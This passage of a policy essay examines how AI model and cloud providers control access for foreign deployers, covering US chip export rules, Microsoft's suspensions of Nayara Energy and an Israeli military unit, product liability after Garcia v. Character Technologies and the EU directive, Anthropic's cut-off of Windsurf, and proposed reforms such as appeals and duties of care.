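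For an AI laboratory, 757 chips is a modest number, but with that many a Chinese company could stay under the threshold and still train a model good enough for a talking toy. DeepSeek says training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, whose raw speed is about the same as the H200's. A customer with 757 H200s could do the same training in about five months. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, the default model for FoloToy's bear. The company would need about ten months, with its chips running at full speed throughout, to reach the amount of computing at which Egan and Heim would have started to check it.

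Operators have to count linked data centres together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to work as a unified whole. It is less clear how operators should count customers. The Bureau's text refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another, so two unrelated Chinese firms with 400 H200s each may or may not exceed the limit together. One firm could also stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of three unconnected operators.

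### What an operator has to find out

Whether the sender needs a licence depends on what it knows. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so an operator can't protect itself by not asking. The Bureau expects data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls those customers, even through other companies. Anthropic has been trying to apply a similar test to its customers since 2025. The Singapore firm in the earlier example, which a Chinese company controls through a holding company, would probably fail both tests, but under the government's rule its data centre could apply for a licence.

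A change of use after the chips arrive can also require a licence. For example, an operator in Malaysia that buys chips to serve German hospitals needs one if it later rents 800 H200s to a Chinese company. Operators that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A foreign operator with no American assets may fear losing next year's chips more than a fine, because so few companies make such chips. The Bureau thus uses Nvidia's position to discipline data centres, as it used Anthropic's position in June to control who could use a model.

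The United States is also putting pressure on foreign governments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

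Smugglers also get around controls on hardware. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. That is a large amount for goods that have to pass through a port. Resellers of model access don't have to ship anything, so they are probably harder to stop.

### Whether selling access to a model counts

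A company in Shanghai that pays a model provider to answer its questions still relies on chips, even though it rents none. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and the Bureau says it is worried about running advanced models as well as training them. Read broadly, the rule could cover a customer whose questions keep more than 757 H200s in use.

The Bureau's summary does not mention that situation, and under its older opinions remote use of software is not an export, which suggests the opposite conclusion. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably but does not entirely reverse it. A large Chinese customer of a model hosted in Singapore would be wise to get legal advice on whether the rule applies.

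American model providers do much of their computing in the United States, where the rule seems not to apply. It covers chips that someone exports or moves within a foreign country, and a chip in Virginia can process requests from Shanghai without being moved.

The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap by letting the department require a licence to use a controlled item from abroad over a network, as well as to ship it. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as forthcoming legislation. Chinese companies seem to take the threat seriously. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Reuters reported in November, citing three unnamed people, that some had contacted data centres abroad about reserving capacity before the rules tightened. Reserving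 capacity is a weaker precaution than hoarding chips, because a later rule can end a rental.

Even the Act might not give the department a simple way to control access to models. The November rule abolished the export category that the Biden administration had created for *model weights*, the numbers that make up a model. If a model is no longer on the control list, a law on remote access to controlled items would mainly apply to the chips that run it.

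None of this is likely to affect the Turkish toy company. It isn't Chinese, and it could run V3 itself on one rented server with eight H200s, about 1 per cent of what the rule allows a Chinese company.

### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Microsoft cut off two foreign customers in 2025, one in response to a government's sanctions and the other to enforce its own terms.

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, at Vadinar in Gujarat. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union added Nayara to its sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and Nayara's employees lost access to their Outlook email and to Teams, which they used for calls and messages.

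Nayara said that neither American nor Indian law required Microsoft to cut off its services, and India's government does not accept sanctions that other countries impose unilaterally. At the end of July the company asked the Delhi High Court to order Microsoft to restore the services. It complained that Microsoft had relied on its own interpretation of European law and had blocked Nayara's access to its own data, although Nayara had paid for its licences in full. It also began moving its email to Rediff, an Indian company.

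Microsoft restored the services on 30 July, eight days after suspending them, and its lawyers informed the court. The case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension was lawful. Microsoft said it was talking to the European Union about how to keep the services running.

Nayara was still on the sanctions list, so the law had not changed in those eight days. Perhaps the law had never required Microsoft to suspend everything, or perhaps Microsoft found a way to supply Nayara without involving its European subsidiaries. The company has not said which. It had reason to be cautious at first, because breaching EU sanctions can be a crime in the member states, while wrongly suspending one Indian customer might do it little harm. A model provider with a European subsidiary would have the same reasons to suspend a customer before consulting its lawyers.

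The case shows how much reach a supplier can have abroad. The European Union could not have switched off an Indian company's email by itself, but an American supplier did so within four days, apparently without an order addressed to it. However, Nayara had broken no Indian law, and thousands of the people who lost their email had nothing to do with Rosneft's shareholding.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

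On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper later put the collection at up to 8,000 terabytes, held in a data centre in the Netherlands.

Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after protests by its employees, the company announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered a second review, with the law firm Covington & Burling.

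On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The rest of the ministry kept its services, including protection against cyberattacks.

The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own accounts, internal documents and messages. They did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records showed that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, but not what was on the recordings. Microsoft had known who its customer was and that it was using storage, but it learned what the storage was for only through journalists with sources inside the unit.

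Microsoft's withdrawal came seven weeks after the report, compared with about a day in FoloToy's case. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself. The recordings were moved quickly even though 8,000 terabytes would be far harder to transfer to a new supplier than FoloToy's system prompt.

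### Quantity and content

Microsoft knew that its customer was the defence ministry but could not tell intercepted phone calls from other files. A model provider would have had different evidence. If the unit had sent transcripts of the calls to a hosted model for translation, the provider would have received the text, and a classifier might have flagged thousands of private conversations in Arabic. But the provider might not have known that the customer was an army, because a software contractor could have held the account.

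Different kinds of knowledge about customers help with different dangers. Training an advanced model takes so much computing that a cloud provider can detect it from the customer's bill, and a volume threshold exempts nearly every other customer. The harm a talking toy can do doesn't depend on how much its maker uses the model, so the same kind of threshold would exempt the low-volume deployers, which are the hardest for foreign authorities to find.

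Thorough identity checks also cost a cloud company much less, relative to what the customer pays, than they cost a model provider. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, renting 757 H200s costs about $20 million a year. If tracing the customer's owners through three countries costs $10,000, the cloud company spends 0.05 per cent of that revenue. The toy company pays its model provider $20,000 a year, so the same investigation would take half of it.

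Refusing to supply chips also does more damage than refusing to supply a model, because chips can't be downloaded. In his report on the Nvidia quota, Downing says a rack of B300 chips sells for $2.8 million on the black market, whereas a deployer that loses a model can get a free substitute. But the two kinds of control are connected, because many of these substitutes come from Chinese laboratories that rent American chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes these laboratories as losing access to chips and American models at the same time. If the November rule slows these laboratories, their next open-weight models may lag further behind, and a provider's refusal would then do a deployer more harm. This would not make refusals more effective for toys, because the models already available are good enough for them.

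A cloud company could still matter if the toy company rents a server from it to run an open-weight model. The cloud company could refuse to serve a violator if somebody identified the violator. It probably wouldn't discover the violation itself, because a company that only measures usage can't tell whether a toy bear is explaining sexual fetishes or reading a bedtime story.

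## Who answers for the provider's decisions

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy did not help any child who had already talked to the bear. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to harm from an AI product: *recourse* stops the harm, *repair* corrects it, *reparation* compensates the victim, and *prevention* avoids the harm beforehand. A provider that cuts off a deployer can stop a harm and perhaps prevent the next one, but this does not compensate the victim, who usually needs a court for that. A deployer that loses access by mistake also needs somewhere to complain, and outsiders need enough information to judge how the provider uses its power.

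### An injured child and the usage policy

Suppose the Turkish toy company ignores the provider's safety rules for children's products, and its bear tells a six-year-old in Lyon where to find matches. She burns her hand. Her family probably can't sue anyone for breaking those rules, because the family isn't a party to the contract between the company and the provider. Californian law makes an exception for outsiders, but only if benefiting them was one of the parties' motivating purposes. A provider would say it wrote its policy to protect itself. Irish law, which would govern a French toy company's contract with Anthropic, is even stricter.

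The policy may still help the family as evidence. A provider that has told toy makers to check ages and filter answers will find it hard to argue that it couldn't foresee the danger.

The family therefore has to rely on *tort* law, which covers wrongs that don't depend on a contract. The toy company is the obvious defendant, but it may be hard to reach or have no money. The provider is easy to find and can pay. Courts in many places, including California, will also enforce a foreign judgment for compensation, even though they won't collect a foreign fine. The difficulty is showing that the provider is liable for a product it didn't make.

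### Garcia v. Character Technologies

An American case came close to answering that question. Character.AI is an app that lets users chat with fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had supplied the company with computing power. According to her complaint, the app's founders developed its underlying technology while working at Google. Google refused to release that technology in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company.

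In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims go ahead, including two that matter for model providers. At that stage the court had to assume her account was true, so it decided only whether Google could be liable if she proved it.

Garcia's first claim was that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component into the product and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing power without which there would have been no product. The court found these allegations sufficient. It would have rejected the claim if Character Technologies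 had merely used similar technology that Google had published.

She also claimed that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. For this she had to show actual knowledge, which requires more than ignoring warning signs, and substantial assistance, which requires more than providing generic business services. Google's researchers had allegedly identified the dangers, and Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies.

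The court distinguished the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could bring product liability claims over design choices, such as the failure to check users' ages. The court also said it was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

A provider that sells the same model to anyone with a credit card is in a stronger legal position than Google was. The burned child's family could argue that the model was a defective component, but they would struggle to show that the provider had helped build the bear. Their case would be stronger if the provider's engineers had worked with the toy company.

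The knowledge test also gives providers a reason not to look for dangers. A provider that asks whether children will use a product and investigates complaints may learn that a toy is dangerous, and is then exposed to liability if it keeps supplying the model, while a provider that asks nothing can say it never knew. Negligence law partly corrects this because it also covers risks that a company should have foreseen, and the court let Garcia's negligence claims proceed too.

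Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Google denied creating or managing the app or any component of it, and that Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling "historic". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, is more critical of the ruling and attributes it partly to the judge's uncertainty about a new technology.

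No court decided whether Google was liable. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants also settled four similar cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The early ruling shows that a claim against a supplier can get past the first stage, but other judges don't have to follow it.

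### The EU's new liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software whether the user installs it or uses it over a network, and treats software developers as manufacturers, according to the recital reproduced by Lexaris. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. EUbusiness notes that the rules ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes it excessively hard to meet.

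The Directive also deals with manufacturers abroad. If the Turkish company's bear is defective, the family can claim from the importer or from the company's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, they can claim from a *fulfilment service provider*, a firm that stores and ships goods for others, as Bird & Bird's *EU Revised Product Liability Directive 2024* explains. Like the AI Act's rules on importers, these rules work much better for a toy than for a chatbot in a browser.

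The model provider can be liable too. According to the European Parliament's summary, the maker of a defective component is liable if the manufacturer built the component into a product and it made the product defective. But a component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. The provider could argue that its model was safe for general use, and that the toy company made it dangerous by putting it in a bear without a filter. This defence would be weaker if the provider had sold a setting for children and that setting had failed.

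The provider may also point out that the Directive does not treat information as a product. The family would answer that their complaint is about a missing safeguard, much as Garcia's was about the missing age check. Courts have not yet decided how this distinction applies to a model that generates text.

The Directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. The burned child would qualify, but a child who had only heard something unsuitable probably wouldn't.

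Product Law Perspective (2026) reminds businesses that they can't exclude or limit their liability to injured people by contract. This matters because providers try to avoid so much responsibility through their contracts. *Can we rely on information sharing?* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) examined five developers' terms in October 2023 and found that all of them supplied their models "as is" and disclaimed most types of damages. Anthropic's terms went furthest at the time, requiring business customers to cover essentially any claim related to their access, even if the customers had broken no rule.

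Such clauses can determine who finally pays, though they don't bind the child. Suppose a court orders the provider to pay her €200,000, and its contract entitles it to recover the money from the toy company. If the toy company is bankrupt, the provider bears the loss. It therefore has a reason to ask, before it opens an account, whether a toy maker has insurance.

John McGinnis, a law professor quoted by JURIST, opposes liability without fault for AI. He argues that courts can't foresee all its consequences, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits outweigh their harms. His worry is reasonable for systems whose benefits are hard for a court to see, but less persuasive for a talking toy, whose maker can add a filter or sell a stuffed bear that doesn't talk.

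### How each company can point to another

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) treats accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a body that can impose consequences. In an AI supply chain, it may be hard to say who owes the explanation. Each company can see only so far along the chain, and the paper calls this limit the company's *accountability horizon*.

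After the accident in Lyon, the toy company can say that it didn't train the model and can't inspect it. The provider can say that it sold a general-purpose model and didn't choose a six-year-old as the user. A reseller between them can say that it only passed on text. All of this may be true. Cobbe and colleagues point out that assessing a risk requires knowing both how a system was made and how people will use it, and that often no company knows both. Know-your-customer checks help, but they let a provider see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

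*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly argues that owning the finished system doesn't by itself make a company responsible for layers it can't control.

This seems fair to the companies, but it can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a court holds the toy company 70 per cent responsible for the child's €200,000 loss and the provider 30 per cent. If each owes only its own share and the toy company has disappeared, the child gets €60,000. The Directive avoids this by letting her claim the full amount from any liable company, which must then try to recover the others' shares. The companies that did business with an offshore deployer therefore bear the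 risk that it disappears, instead of the child.

### A deployer cut off by mistake

A deployer that loses access may recover little under its contract. Suppose a false alarm leads a provider to close the toy company's account in December, costing it $400,000 in Christmas sales. Terms like Anthropic's would rule out a claim for the lost profits and cap any other claim at $20,000, which might not cover a lawyer and an arbitrator. Quick reinstatement would help the company far more than damages, but it usually depends on an appeal to the provider itself.

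European law gives businesses stronger rights against online platforms. Most of these rights would not help the toy company.

| EU law | What a business can get | Why it may not help the toy company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, 2019 | Written reasons, usually 30 days' notice of termination, and a complaints procedure | It protects businesses established in the EU that use a service to reach consumers, such as a marketplace |
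| Digital Services Act | Written reasons and, on larger platforms, an internal appeal and an outside dispute body | It covers companies that carry or store other people's information, and an API that generates answers may not qualify |
| Competition law | An order to restore supply, or damages | The provider must be dominant in its market |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation. Even while it applies, a French toy company would have trouble using it, because the provider supplies a component of the toy and doesn't introduce the company to customers.

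Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2024), in *Private Ordering and Generative AI*, examined providers' terms in early 2023. They found that providers presented themselves as neutral intermediaries, like search engines or social media, although their models generate the content themselves. Yet the providers avoided the rules that increasingly apply to such intermediaries.

Competition law could reach further, since it also applies to foreign companies whose conduct affects the EU market. EU courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant, and the Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40 per cent. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40 per cent of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. A deployer would therefore probably need to show dominance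 in a narrower market, such as models for programming.

If it could, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about Google's Android Auto would help. The court held that a dominant company that has opened its platform to other businesses may have to give a business access even if that business could manage without it. The platform owner can still refuse for good reasons, such as security, so the judgment wouldn't help a toy company whose bear was unsafe. Even if the bear was safe, the company might go bankrupt before a court ruled.

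A court in the deployer's own country may act faster. Nayara got its email back two days after asking the Delhi High Court for help, though the court never ruled on who was right.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf, an American start-up, sold a programming tool that let users choose among several models, including Claude. In early May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

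Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and also cited a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the computing capacity. It stopped offering Claude directly to users on free plans and trials, though people with their own Anthropic accounts could still connect them. It also temporarily cut the price of using Google's Gemini.

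Anthropic had another interest in the matter, because its own Claude Code competed with Windsurf. A company may reasonably decline to supply its main rival, especially when capacity is short. But OpenAI didn't own Windsurf at the time and never bought it. By mid-July Google had hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another start-up, Cognition, had bought the rest of the company. Ramzanali and Rajan later found that Windsurf's default model was based on Claude. The feared sale to OpenAI had been a prospect for about two months, but some of Windsurf's users had already left.

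Nobody accused Windsurf of harming anyone, and Kaplan gave his reasons openly. It would be more worrying if a provider dropped a competitor and called it a safety decision. A deployer abroad that received only a vague notice couldn't tell whether safety was the real reason, and neither could a regulator.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality law for the United States to prevent such conflicts. It has precedents in telephone regulation and in the duties that English courts have placed on innkeepers since at least the fourteenth century. The law would bar a provider from discriminating unreasonably between customers in similar positions, including its own products and companies it has invested in, and from using a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. The provider would also have to publish its policies on denying service.

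Their draft lets providers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries. Under US law, these can include companies with as little as 20 per cent adversary ownership, so most of Anthropic's ownership rule would still be allowed. Providers could also act against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity.

The draft has no explicit exception for products that are lawful but unsafe, such as FoloToy's bear. OpenAI could argue that the maker of an unsafe toy is not in the same situation as the maker of a safe one. FoloToy might answer that other bears running on OpenAI's models stayed on sale. A neutrality law could push a provider to enforce its rules more evenly, but it could also make a cautious provider slower to act against anyone. An exception for serious risks to users would reduce that danger, if the provider had to show evidence of the risk.

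### What the public can see

Outsiders can't judge whether a provider enforces its rules fairly without knowing what it does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its 2023 edition had indicators for whether a company explained how it enforced its usage policy, told users why it had acted against them, and described a way to appeal. A company could meet all three without disclosing how many of its bans were wrong.

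In the latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, 13 companies scored an average of 41 out of 100, 17 points lower than the year before and four points higher than in 2023 (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) treats the drop as evidence that the industry is withholding key information. But the average also fell partly because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The researchers also asked more about use and monitoring (*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), the subjects that matter most for enforcement.

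A 2026 report by Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, looked more directly at what happens after release, including how 13 providers report incidents and policy violations. The organisation had to review more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). A consumer authority in a small country is unlikely to have the staff for a review of that size.

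### Who should make the rules

The broadest objection to providers' power is that it lacks legitimacy. A few companies, most of them American, decide what businesses and users in countries such as Turkey and France may do with a widely used technology, though nobody there voted for their rules. Edwards and colleagues argue that democratically made legislation should control the risks of generative AI, and warn against repeating the imbalance of power that developed between social media companies and their users. They accept that private terms were probably still the most significant form of governance when they wrote.

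The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Few people would defend a right to make sexual images of children. But countries disagree about adult fiction, policing and the ownership of companies, and a provider's rule on these matters can override a foreign legislature's choice. A provider may also be responding to pressure from its own government, as when Anthropic shut off two models for everyone in June 2026.

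Providers can answer that refusing to do business is an ordinary freedom. A printer can decline a leaflet without holding a vote, and the customer can go elsewhere. A company that had to supply everyone might also have to help a deployer it believed was hurting children. If the toy company's own government is uninterested and the child's government can't reach it, the provider may be the only one able to intervene, and taking away its right to refuse wouldn't give that power to a parliament.

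This is a good answer when the customer has alternatives, as the toy company does. It is weaker when several providers refuse together, or when only one has the capability the customer needs. In those cases, the provider should owe the customer more reasons and more review. It can offer less of both for ordinary refusals.

### Figures, reasons and an outside appeal

The easiest reform would be for providers to publish better figures. A provider might report, for example, that in six months it suspended 40 makers of children's products, 25 after its own monitoring and 15 after outside complaints, and that 12 appealed and five regained access. Readers could then see that outside complaints had led to more than a third of the suspensions and that appeals succeeded fairly often. Large online platforms already have to send the reasons for their content decisions to a public EU database. Model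 providers could publish totals without naming customers, which would protect businesses they had wrongly suspended.

A deployer also needs specific reasons for the decision in its own case. Giving reasons can help violators avoid detection when they run a network of false accounts, but that risk hardly applies to a toy built on the model. The provider can quote the conversation and name the rule without explaining how its classifier works, and an honest company can then fix the product.

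Letting deployers appeal to an outside body would address the provider's conflict of interest. One possible model is the EU's Digital Services Act, under which certified bodies review platforms' decisions and the platform usually pays most of the cost. The bodies' rulings aren't binding, which limits the protection but makes the system easier to accept. Suppose 200 banned deployers appeal in a year and the provider pays $300 for each review, or $60,000 in total. If the reviewers find 100 mistakes and the provider reinstates those customers, who each pay $2,000 a year, it regains $200,000 in annual revenue.

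How soon a provider cuts off access should depend on the danger. A toy that tells children where to find matches should lose access before the appeal, with a promise of a decision within days. A company like Windsurf should normally keep its access until the reviewer has decided, because a few more weeks of service would endanger nobody.

### A duty of care and someone to sue

None of these reforms makes a provider look for harm. A legal *duty of care* would require it to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm from its customers' products. A *safe harbour* would protect a provider that had taken defined steps, such as asking whether a product is for children, reviewing riskier products, and acting on credible complaints within a few days. It would also remove the advantage of not knowing, since a provider that never asked would not be protected.

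The steps would have to cover results as well as paperwork. OpenAI had a policy and a monitoring system before PIRG tested the bear, and a safe harbour that required only these would have protected it. Regulators could buy and test a few products each year, then check whether the provider's review had found the same faults.

In the EU, a safe harbour could protect providers from fines but not from injured people's claims under the Product Liability Directive, because national law can't limit those claims. That division seems right, because fines depend on how carefully the provider behaved, while compensation depends on whether the product was defective.

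Heavy liability could still hurt small deployers. If a provider expects to pay an average of $1,000 a year in claims for each maker of children's products, it loses money on any that pays only $500 a year, however careful that company is. The provider may refuse them all, or ask for insurance and charge safer companies less. The second response is better for deployers but requires the provider to examine their products.

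A last possibility is to make deployers appoint a local representative wherever they sell. The provider could ask for the representative's name before opening an account, so the requirement would reach companies that ignore the EU AI Act's narrower rule on representatives. A representative who only forwards letters would help an authority contact the deployer. One who is liable for compensation, as an authorised representative can be under the Directive, would help the injured child much more, but would charge more for taking on that liability.

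If a representative costs $1,500 a year in each country, a toy company selling in ten countries would pay $15,000 a year, equal to three quarters of its bill for the model. It might stop selling in the smallest markets or lie about where it sells. One representative for a whole region, as in the EU, would cost less. A country outside such a bloc could accept a cheaper arrangement, in which the deployer agrees to receive legal papers by email and gives the provider proof of insurance that covers the country's residents.
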